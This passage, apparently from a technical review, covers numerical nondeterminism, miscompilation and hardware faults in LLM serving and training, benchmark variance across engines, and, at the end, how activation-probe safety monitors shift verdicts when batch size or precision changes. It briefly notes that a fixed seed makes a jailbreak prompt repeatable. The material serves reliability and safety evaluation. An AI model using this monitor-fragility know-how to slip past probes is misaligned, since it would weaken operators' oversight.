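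Batch effects are also a poor substitute for sampling. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Sampling would choose "butter" about half the time. Greedy decoding would choose it only when rounding put it ahead of "eggs", which depends on the server's load. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, sampling would choose "butter" 40% of the time, but greedy decoding would almost never choose it.

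One of their objections does apply to some deterministic services. If an attacker finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a fixed seed makes that prompt work every time. SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, uses seed 42 unless the request specifies another. A service can avoid this problem by choosing a new seed for each request and recording it.

For ordinary use, the variation may not be worth removing. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school maths problems through standard SGLang at three levels of load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 of them, but its final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. The case for determinism is stronger when an individual output matters. Qi and colleagues tested 188 function-calling requests, and two produced a different call when the batch changed. An agent would have acted on those calls. The same variation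 affects benchmark scores and safety monitors, and it can destabilise reinforcement learning. A team that needs repeatable outputs only for audits or evaluations can run a separate deterministic server, so that the overhead doesn't affect other users.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce different logits from those the model specifies. For example, the invented miscompilation that divides by 127 instead of 128 would be batch-invariant, because it makes the same mistake in every batch. In the Feynman test, a model with that fault could produce the same wrong text 1,000 times, and this would count as a perfect result.

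Qin and colleagues' serving system, Vosti, has machine-checked proofs that batching and caching don't change a request's logits. The proofs assume that the Triton compiler works correctly, so they don't rule out changes caused by compiler bugs.

Deterministic modes also run different kernels from standard modes. A miscompiled kernel that the standard server uses only for large batches may never run in deterministic mode, so a team has to test correctness in the mode its users get.

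## Keeping compiled training runs correct

A fault during training can corrupt the model itself, rather than just individual answers as in serving, because the optimiser uses each step's gradients to update the weights. If a kernel returns a wrong gradient even once, every later step starts from wrong weights. The error also spreads between devices, because GPUs training a model together exchange intermediate results and gradients at every step.

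These errors are slow to show up in the loss. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed 10% of tensor values during training, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. At first, the loss differed by less than 5% from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On a GPU with a real hardware defect, tensor values went wrong well before the loss did.

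Compiled and eager runs can drift apart even when both are correct. Optimisers such as Adam use an operation called addcdiv, which computes input + value × (a / b). TorchInductor's version used to round slightly differently from eager mode's, and PyTorch's developers say the differences accumulated over thousands of steps. They have since fixed this on NVIDIA and Intel GPUs, but other rounding differences remain. Comparing a compiled run's loss curve with an eager run's is a weak test for bugs, whether the curves slowly separate or stay similar.

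### Two incidents

OLMo is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Li and colleagues report that a torch.compile bug kept an OLMo model from converging during training, and that its performance dropped drastically. The PyTorch bug report they cite has a narrower title, "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evals are tests that the training program runs on the model at intervals.

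The two descriptions could mean very different amounts of damage. If compilation affected only the tests, the scores were wrong but the weights were fine. If it affected the training step, the weights were bad and the team would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Scores fall in both cases, but a team can tell them apart by loading a saved checkpoint and running the same tests in eager mode. If the scores recover, the problem was in the compiled evaluation.

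The other incident occurred in the ByteDance run, which trained a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs. A timing fault corrupted a few rows of the embedding gradients, and the first warning was an alert on the gradient norm, a measure of the gradients' overall size. According to Zhou and colleagues, expert developers then spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels, but made no progress.

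The fault was a race between GPU threads. During the backward pass of step 3080, it corrupted a few gradient values on one GPU, and the optimiser wrote them into that GPU's part of the embedding table. The forward pass of step 3081 read the bad weights and spread the error to the other GPUs in the group and to all later layers. The loss barely changed at first. By the time the loss curves visibly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong values.

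Repeating the run made the search harder because the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. In one later run, the fault occurred around step 1535. The developers also focused on the forward pass where they saw the symptoms, but the cause was in the preceding backward pass. The faulty kernel came from PyTorch's own library, not from torch.compile, and had contained the race for seven years. A race in a compiled kernel would be just as hard to find by repeating the run.

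### Finding the first wrong operation

OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues built at ByteDance, uses four steps to find the first operation whose result differs by even one bit between a suspect run and a reference run.

1. **Remove avoidable randomness.** Both runs use the same checkpoint, data order and random seeds. OpGuard turns off autotuning, selects deterministic library kernels and fixes the order in which GPUs add up their gradients. It doesn't control the timing of threads, because a correct kernel should return the same bits whatever the timing.
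2. **Take fingerprints.** A short eager run identifies the operations that every version of the model must perform, such as a linear layer or a normalisation. In the full run, OpGuard reduces the inputs and outputs of each one to a 32-bit number.
3. **Align the two runs.** Fusion and overlapping work can change the order of the records or leave some out. OpGuard pairs records that have the same operation, shape, number format and GPU position, and leaves the rest unpaired.
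4. **Report the first mismatch.** Everything before it matched, so the engineer can start there and follow the error forwards.

The fingerprint combines all of a tensor's 32-bit pieces with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. For example, the four-bit pieces 0101 and 0011 give 0110. If a fault turns the first piece into 0111, the fingerprint becomes 0100. Any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint, whereas rounding can hide a small error in an ordinary sum. But the order of the pieces doesn't affect the result, so swapping two rows leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Errors that flip the same bits in two pieces also cancel out.

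ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures that simpler checks hadn't resolved, and it led them to the faulty operation or the first operation to use its output. By their own estimates, the embedding race took 15 minutes to diagnose with OpGuard. A race in another embedding kernel took five minutes, compared with eight days by hand. OpGuard also pinpointed eight of ten problems from open-source projects. A lighter mode that runs alongside normal training found 21 machines with silent hardware corruption, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

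At least three of the 20 failures came from legitimate differences in rounding rather than wrong computations: two implementations converted to bf16 at different points, two versions of the optimiser accumulated numbers differently, and two network layouts added gradients in different orders. OpGuard found where the runs diverged, but an engineer had to decide whether the difference mattered.

The main requirement is a comparable reference run. For nine of the 20 failures, rerunning the same job was enough. This works for races and intermittent hardware faults, but a miscompiled kernel usually produces the same error every time, so the two runs would match. To find a miscompilation, the reference must be compiled differently, for instance with an older compiler version, or not compiled at all. If the reference is an eager run in bf16, the compiled run must also round as eager mode does. Even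 then, the first mismatch may be harmless, because a fused kernel may add numbers in a different order.

OpGuard's standard debugging mode slows training by 25 to 45%, and checking every operation nearly doubles training time. On a new model, engineers usually have to dismiss two to ten harmless differences, such as those in unused padding. Replaying a job on fewer machines can also make the fault disappear. One failure on 1,024 machines didn't recur on 512 because the smaller group didn't include the defective machine.

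### Checking rules while the model trains

A reference run isn't always available, and few teams will do one before they suspect a problem. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which instead checks a single run against invariants, which are rules that a healthy run should obey.

Their main example is BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split large layers among GPUs but gave every GPU in a group its own copy of the small normalisation layers. A bug in the optimiser limited the size of those layers' gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised its test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7%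 after 4,000.

An invariant that the copies must stay equal would have exposed the bug almost immediately. TrainCheck works out such rules automatically:

1. It records function calls and changes to weights in training programs that work, such as official tutorials.
2. It proposes rules from general templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always follows that one", and keeps those that fit the records.
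3. It works out when each rule applies. Here, the weights must be equal only if every GPU is meant to hold a full copy.
4. It checks the relevant rules continuously in the new training run.

TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real errors that the researchers had reproduced, each within one training iteration. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries, and developers confirmed all six.

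TrainCheck suits compiler faults that break the logic of training. In one PyTorch bug, a missing guard caused a compiled model to stop updating if an iteration ran a forward pass without a backward pass. A rule that the optimiser must change the weights would expose this at once, whereas a slowly changing loss might not. TrainCheck is less likely to detect a few slightly wrong numbers. If every GPU runs the same miscompiled kernel on the same data, the copies still match each other even though they are wrong. OpGuard could detect that error if it had a reference without it.

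Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and the training framework each caused 32%, mathematical operators and hardware 12% each, and the compiler 8%. Most of the cases came from public bug reports, which probably under-represent hardware faults in private clusters. Still, someone with a bad training run should check their own code before the compiler.

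### When one system writes and another learns

Reinforcement learning adds a way for training to go wrong even if every kernel is correct. A language model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most teams generate the answers with a serving system such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate training software, because the two workloads differ. Both systems load the same weights, but their kernels round differently and give slightly different probabilities.

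For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability ratio between the two systems is

r = p_train(y | x) / p_gen(y | x) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where dᵢ is the difference between the two log-probabilities of token i. If every difference is 0, the ratio is 1. A difference of 0.01 changes one token's probability by only about 1%, but the differences add up over a long answer.

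Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and each difference is 0.01 in size. If the differences all have the same sign, they sum to 10, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.01 × √1,000 = 0.32, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. Whether the errors share a sign therefore matters far more than their size on a single token.

Standard training formulas assume that the model being trained also generated the answers. Suppose the training software gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, but the software that generates the answers gives them 60% and 40%. In 100 samples, A appears about 60 times, so training gives it too much weight. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each sample's contribution by r, the training software's probability for that answer divided by the generating software's. A's weight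 is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and B's is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so each answer counts as about 50 samples.

When answers are long, a single answer's weight can be large enough to dominate an update. The weights must average 1 over everything the generator might write, so if most are close to zero, a few must be enormous. Many teams cap the weights, for example at 2, which keeps training steadier but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected. Weighting each token separately avoids huge products, but it ignores how the mismatch changed the probability of the text before that token.

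In the September 2025 article that introduced its batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab tested the alternatives by training a model on maths problems in three ways.

| Method | Difference between generator and trainer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Rose sharply around step 318 | Reward collapsed |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Stable |
| Bitwise identical results | Exactly 0 | Stable |

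The difference here is the KL divergence, the average gap between the two systems' log-probabilities over the generated text. The experiment shows that a mismatch caused by numerical differences alone can accompany a collapse, and that either importance weighting or making the two systems' results identical can prevent one. Both of those runs were stable, so the experiment doesn't show that identical results train a better model than importance weighting.

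*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues instead that the root cause is the coarse rounding of bf16, and reports that using fp16 for both generation and training made learning more stable and improved the results. This explanation is plausible because fp16 has three more fraction bits than bf16, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer. If the log-probability differences shrank in proportion, the difference in the earlier example would fall from 0.01 per token to 0.00125. The ratio would then be about 3.5 if all the errors were in one direction, and 1.04 if their signs were random.

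But fp16 has a much smaller range than bf16, which is why bf16 became popular. Very small gradients round to zero in fp16, so training software usually multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Jiang and colleagues describe how BLOOM's developers had repeated loss explosions with fp16 and reduced them by switching to bf16 and limiting the size of the gradients. The two experiences are compatible, because BLOOM's problem arose while training a very large model from scratch, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts from a trained model. Since the results differed, a team should test fp16 on its own model before relying on it.

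Sharing code between generation and training removes some of the mismatch. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes training software that uses one model definition for both and shares compiled code between them. Compiling the whole loop cut the time for a small Qwen3 model on school maths problems from 446 to 70 seconds, though this doesn't test stability. Using one definition prevents two teams from implementing a layer differently, but it doesn't guarantee identical bits, because generation adds one token at a time while training processes whole answers. Getting identical bits would also require batch-invariant kernels.

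The ratio also helps find compiler faults. After the generator receives new weights and before the next update, r should be close to 1 for almost every answer. If it jumps after a compiler upgrade, one of the two systems has probably changed what it computes. Importance weighting can partly compensate for a miscompiled generator, because it treats the generator as a slightly different model, but it can't correct for a miscompiled trainer, because it assumes the trainer's probabilities are correct. If both systems share a miscompiled kernel, the ratio can stay at exactly 1, so a team still needs to compare the model with an uncompiled version.

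### Compiler fault or faulty GPU

A defective GPU can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) attribute such defects to manufacturing faults that testing missed and to ageing chips. Ageing seems to matter a great deal in ByteDance's cluster, where Zheng and colleagues found that only a quarter of the cases they traced appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after around a year of use.

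These faults are rare on any one GPU but common in a large cluster. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and 1.4% of the failures were silent corruption, or about one case every eight days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which would be about one every five days on a cluster of that size.

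A hardware fault can look like a software bug. In one ByteDance case, a GPU flipped a single bit in a table that assigns tokens to different parts of a model. The program crashed about 30 operations later because two tensors had incompatible shapes, although the code at that point was correct. Engineers spent 14 days on the problem before OpGuard traced it to the flipped bit. In less obvious cases, there is no crash. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy machines with defective ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. The errors in individual gradients were mostly small, but they could still leave a model with different final weights.

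Rerunning a job to see whether a fault recurs does not reliably show whether hardware or software caused it. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from one checkpoint, six of which had loss spikes at varying steps because of a defective GPU. The embedding race also appeared at different steps, but it was a software bug. Repeatable errors can come from hardware too. Some of the defective GPUs failed on every replay of the same work, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

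Turning off the compiler is also an unreliable first test. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication, and all four gave wrong results in fp32 but correct ones in bf16 and fp16. Eager mode may use different kernels or precision from the compiled code, so it can avoid the defective part of the chip and make a hardware fault look like a compiler bug. Even adding code to record intermediate results lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs.

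It is better to start by running the same compiled code on different GPUs. The engineer replays the same training step, with the same checkpoint, data and deterministic settings, on the suspect GPU and on several others of the same model.

| Cause | Suspect GPU | Other GPUs of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Miscompilation | Same wrong result each time | Same wrong result |
| Race in a kernel | Result may vary | Result may vary |
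| Defective GPU | Wrong always or sometimes | Agree with each other and stay correct |

The other GPUs must run the same compiled kernels, which requires either turning autotuning off or copying its choices to them. An intermittent race condition may appear only after many replays.

ByteDance's SDCHunter system automates this comparison. It splits the cluster into two halves that process the same batch and compares fingerprints of the tensors passed between groups of layers, which adds about 3% to the running time. Once it has found the part of the cluster where the fingerprints differ, engineers can remove those machines and resume training while a more detailed replay identifies the defective GPU. SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents. The usual stress tests, which repeat operations such as large matrix multiplications, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many defects appear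 only with particular kernels and values.

The comparison depends on deterministic training, which slowed ByteDance's training by less than 0.01%. Deterministic serving modes cause a much larger slowdown. However, ByteDance had written its own deterministic kernels where the standard ones weren't repeatable, and teams without them may lose more speed. According to PyTorch's release notes, torch.compile has followed PyTorch's deterministic mode since version 2.10.

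Another way to catch hardware faults is to run every operation twice. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, reduced the overhead to between 3 and 14% by using time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. The method does not protect against miscompilations.

If the error recurs when the compiled code runs on another GPU, the next step is to find which compilation stage causes it. PyTorch's "eager" backend stops compilation right after graph capture, and "aot_eager" stops it just before TorchInductor. In *Debugging story*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum about a model that generated garbage text, both backends gave correct results, which pointed to TorchInductor. PyTorch's tool for shrinking a failing model then broke on this one, leaving the developer with thousands of operations to search. For a training fault, the same test also has to compare gradients and updated weights.

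## Reading benchmark scores from compiled models

An evaluator often has two scores for the same weights, such as the developer's published result and one from a compiled copy, and must decide whether the difference is meaningful. The scores can differ widely even when nothing is broken. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answered 16 of the 30 questions in the AIME'24 maths competition correctly on four A100 GPUs with a batch size of 16, but only 11 on two A100s with a batch size of 32. Both runs used bf16 and greedy decoding, so the difference between 53.3% and 36.7% is probably due to rounding alone.

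These results come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on nondeterminism that Zhao and colleagues cite. (This is not the Yuan who studied TorchDynamo bugs.)

### How far greedy scores spread

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were AIME'24, the 500 maths problems of MATH500, and the easy, medium and hard parts of the programming test LiveCodeBench. They ran each model on vLLM in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated everything in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of greedy accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

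| Model | AIME'24: bf16 | fp16 | fp32 | MATH500: bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper's largest figure is a standard deviation of 9.2 points across 12 scores on 30 questions, but the abstract describes it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which sounds like a range. With that standard deviation, the best and worst scores must be at least six questions, or 20 points, apart.

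The set-ups differed in hardware and batch size, not in the compiler. But compilation also changes how kernels split sums and where they round, so a correctly compiled bf16 model could vary in much the same way.

bf16 is the least stable format because it rounds the most coarsely. On AIME'24, the probability that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave its top token had a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points across the A100 set-ups in bf16, and 0.07 in fp16. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first two probabilities have a ratio of 1.133, or e^0.125, so the logits were probably 0.125 apart. That is a single bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and losing it left the two words practically tied. Whether such a swap changes the final answer is largely luck, which may be why fp16 accuracy wasn't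 always steadier than bf16.

The longer a model reasons, the more likely rounding is to change its output. If two set-ups choose different tokens 0.1% of the time, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of containing a difference, and a 10,000-token answer almost certainly contains one. A reasoning model may then try another method, or fail to finish within its limit of 32,768 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in bf16, the length of the answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

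That contrast partly reflects the test's design, because the ordinary models were limited to generating 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also answers only about 11% of AIME'24 correctly, so few of its answers can change from right to wrong. On MATH500, where it answers about three-quarters correctly, its accuracy varied almost as much as that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Using fp32 removes most of the spread, but Yuan and colleagues say that it doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16, converts each layer's weights to fp32 just before use, and does all the arithmetic in fp32. It got 13 AIME'24 questions right in each of the six A100 set-ups, as fp32 did. Its score on the easy part of LiveCodeBench still varied between 73.1% and 74.2%, so it makes changes rare but doesn't eliminate them. LayerCast uses 34% less memory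 than fp32, which is about a third more than bf16 if fp32 needs twice as much. The paper gives no running time for LayerCast, but it probably saves little time over fp32 because the arithmetic is still fp32.

A stable score isn't necessarily representative. Greedy decoding produces one answer to each question, and fp32 makes the model produce the same answer every time. The model got 13 answers right this way, a score of 43.3%, but it averaged 54.4% over 64 fp32 runs with random sampling.

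### One changed answer in thirty

On a 30-question test, one changed answer is worth 3.3 points. Suppose an eager model gets 16 right and its compiled version 14. The gap is 6.7 points but only two answers. To find out whether it is real, the evaluator can sample answers randomly and run each version k times with different seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

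s × √(2/k).

In Yuan and colleagues' sampling experiments, 16-run averages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.7 points across set-ups. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 5 points for a single run.

| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Gap unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 14.1 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
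| 16 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

The last column is twice the standard error. Chance alone would produce a larger gap about one time in 20. A gap of 6.7 points means little after one run each, but chance is a poor explanation if the gap is still that large after 16 runs each.

The runs must be independent. In fp32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same 16-run average, 11.46%, in all six set-ups. The set-ups evidently used the same seeds, and rounding in fp32 changed too few tokens to affect the score, so the six results count as only one measurement. Repeating a greedy run on a deterministic server also adds no information.

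On a larger test, comparing the two versions question by question is more sensitive than comparing totals. For example, on a test of 1,319 questions, the eager model might get 60 right that the compiled model gets wrong, and the compiled model might get 30 right that the eager model gets wrong. The compiled model's score is then lower by 30 questions, or 2.3 points. If the evaluator treats the scores as separate samples, with accuracy near 78%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the loss could easily be chance. But if rounding were the only cause, each of the 90 changed questions should be equally likely to favour either version. The net difference would then typically be about √90, or 9.5 questions, so a loss of 30 is strong evidence of a systematic difference.

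### Faults that survive averaging

Averaging scores over several runs reduces only the error that varies between runs. If a miscompiled kernel makes a model fail the same two questions on a 30-question benchmark every time, and it would otherwise have answered them correctly, its average over many runs will still be about 6.7 points too low.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) shows how large a systematic difference can be. It tests five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five serving engines, with Hugging Face Transformers as the reference. Every engine used fp16, greedy decoding, a batch size of one and the same H100 GPU. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% with Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally. Each score was identical across 12 seeds, so averaging over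 seeds did not narrow the gap.

Ollama's answers differed from the reference on about 361 questions, and Ollama got 219 fewer right. If those disagreements were random, the net difference would typically be about 19 or less.

Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two Ollama defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which discourages the model from reusing tokens, and turning that off added 11.67 points. Another engine, LMDeploy, scored 73.54% because it also added a start token. Removing the token raised its score by 4.70 points, to within a quarter of a point of the reference. Neither kernels nor the compiler caused any of these differences.

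Numerical differences remained after these corrections, but they had no consistent direction. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses work on the shared beginnings of prompts, raised this model's score on the 198-question science test GPQA by 3.54 points (seven answers) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points (one answer) in another engine, llama.cpp. Turning off CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points (three answers).

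The models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3-4B led DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by five questions with Transformers but trailed it by one with LMDeploy.

### The same weights on different hosts

Companies that host open models make many of these choices for their customers. *Token Arena* (2026) reports that 20 or more providers commonly serve a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sometimes without disclosing choices that affect its behaviour. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran this model 32 times on AIME 2025 at each provider it tested, and the average scores differed noticeably between providers (Willison, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, 2025). If single runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points, chance alone would seldom make two 32-run averages differ by more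 than 2.5 points.

Some developers now test the providers that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built a tool that sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider. The tool then compares the provider's tool calls (requests to run an outside program) with those from Moonshot's official service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. In the November 2025 results listed in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the official service made 1,958 tool calls, Moonshot's Turbo version made 1,984 and the provider Fireworks made 1,703. All the calls had a valid format, so a format check alone would have missed the difference. Making fewer calls isn't necessarily worse, but Fireworks's total differed from the official service's by about ten times as much as Turbo's did.

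Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader set of six checks, released with the Kimi K2.6 model. It includes AIME 2025 because long answers can expose cache bugs and damage from quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits) that short tests can miss. The set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot traced many early complaints to wrong decoding settings, but later found widespread differences between its own service and other providers'. The tests treat Moonshot's service as the reference, so they would count a fault there as correct behaviour. Moonshot also competes with the providers it tests.

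Several causes can produce the same low score, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | What changes | Do more runs remove it? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The text the model receives | No | Compare the exact input tokens |
| Decoding settings | How the host chooses tokens | No | Set temperature, penalties and length limit explicitly |
| Quantisation | The precision of weights or cache | No | Ask which formats the host uses, and run long tests |
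| Correct kernels that round differently | The last digits of the logits | Mostly | Compare logits on fixed text |
| Plain bugs | Anything, including lost or altered output | No | Replay saved requests on another system |

A chat template turns a conversation into the single text that a model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results on vLLM, and advises using versions of Kimi K2 with updated templates. Red Hat (2026) found a problem in a different layer of its gpt-oss service, which passes requests to vLLM through an API server called OGX. Upgrading only OGX lowered the model's tool-calling score, but upgrading both OGX and vLLM raised it.

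Even the claim that two systems use the same weights needs checking. In the experiments for *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), Ollama loaded an fp16 file from its own registry that wasn't identical to the weights the other four systems used.

Rounding probably explains only a minority of the cases that users report. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in serving software and attributes about 19% to numerical precision alone. An August 2026 analysis by the Chinese news outlet QbitAI also blames the software around the model, and counts 734 dependency packages that could degrade a local copy. The English summary, AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Inference Stack Bottleneck* (2026), mentions precision, the order of additions and quantised caches but gives no scores, so it adds little evidence about the size of the effect.

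### When sampling noise matters more

In a correct system, score differences caused by rounding are often small compared with the noise of random sampling. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 64-run scores on AIME'24, averaged over six set-ups, were 54.9% in bf16, 54.5% in fp16 and 54.4% in fp32. The standard deviations across set-ups were 0.37, 0.54 and 0.74 points, so the most precise format had the largest spread. Yuan and colleagues argue that bf16 needs more runs to reach the same confidence. But once rounding changes a token, the rest of the answer is in effect a new random sample, so rounding should add little noise for an evaluator who already uses many different seeds.

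A single greedy run has no sampling noise, but its score can still be several questions higher or lower on another GPU. Averaging over runs also doesn't remove a systematic fault. On a large test, even a small fault can stand out. In Pape and colleagues' GSM8K results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM were all within 0.23 points of each other. A fault that lowered a score by one point would be obvious there but would be hidden by the noise in a few AIME runs.

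The best of several noisy benchmark scores tends to overestimate performance. If a team tries 12 equally good set-ups once each, and scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will on average be about 8 points too high. A team that picks compiler settings by benchmark score should therefore run the benchmark again with the chosen settings and report only the new result.

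An evaluator can measure a system's noise directly by sending it the same requests in a different order. *Exact on Paper* (2026) uses this noise as the baseline for evaluating serving shortcuts. It compares the number of graded answers each shortcut changes with the number that change from reordering alone.

### What an evaluation report should state

Most papers leave out some of the information that readers need. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 that ran language models locally. Of these, 2,257 released no code, and only 36% of those named the engine. A report on a compiled model should include:

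- **Hardware:** the GPU type and number, and how the software split the model among them.
- **Software:** the versions of the serving engine, PyTorch, the compiler and the GPU driver, plus the attention backend.
- **Model and prompt:** the exact weights file, the chat template, all decoding settings and the maximum answer length.
- **Precision:** the formats of the weights, the arithmetic and the cache, including any quantisation.
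- **Batch settings:** the maximum batch size, whether requests ran together, and whether prefix caching or a batch-invariant mode was on.
- **Compiled or eager:** the compiler settings, and any parts that fell back to eager execution. vLLM's batch-invariant mode can turn torch.compile off, so the name of the engine isn't enough.
- **Runs:** the number of runs and their seeds, the average score and answer length, the spread between runs, and the result for every question, so that others can make paired comparisons.

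For a hosted model, the evaluator can't see most of these details. The report should instead give the provider, the exact model name, the date, every setting in the request and any system fingerprint the service returns. If a router chose between providers, the report should also record which one answered each request.

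## Whether safety checks carry over to the compiled model

A developer may run safety tests on an uncompiled model, one prompt at a time, and then deploy a compiled copy that processes dozens of requests together. Both versions have the same weights, but they round differently, and the compiled one may contain a miscompilation. How well the test results carry over depends on the kind of test.

### Probes that read a model's internal state

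An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and predicts, for example, whether a request is harmful. Some companies use probes to monitor for misuse because the model computes the activations anyway and the probe adds little computation. Developers typically train a probe on activations from one build of the model and then use it on another.

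*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's classification. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, fp16 and bf16, and trained 768 probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or spam from ordinary text messages. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, while others read the 5th, 10th or 20th token generated by greedy decoding. Khatri trained each probe on one number format at a batch size of 4, then tested it on the other settings.

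When a probe read the prompt, 0.076% of its verdicts differed between two settings. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% differed. About 96% of the changes at that token came from examples where the two runs had generated different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of those examples, compared with 0.15% of examples where the tokens matched.

| What changed | First token differs | 20th token differs | Verdict changes at prompt | Verdict changes at 20th token |
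|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| Format, fp32 to bf16 | 2.6% | 31.7% | 0.12% | 4.4% |

(For the two larger models, the last row also includes a change of GPU.)

In bf16, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by 0.5 to 1.3% of their overall size. Most examples lie much further than that from a probe's decision boundary, but the top two of the model's roughly 100,000 possible tokens are often nearly tied. The same rounding therefore changed the first token about 15 times as often as it changed a probe's classification.

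Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, because new errors and corrections largely cancel out. At the 20th token, Khatri found that accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average, while the share of verdicts that changed was about nine times as large.

Khatri calls the probes robust because they nearly always give the same verdict on the same text. The changes also favoured neither class, and the probes still ranked the examples in almost the same order. "Robust" is a fair description of the probes, but an operator also needs the whole monitoring system to be stable. In these two-class tasks, the right answer depends only on the prompt, so a verdict that changes with the generated text must be wrong in one of the two runs. If a probe instead judges the generated text, its verdict should change when the text goes from harmless to harmful.

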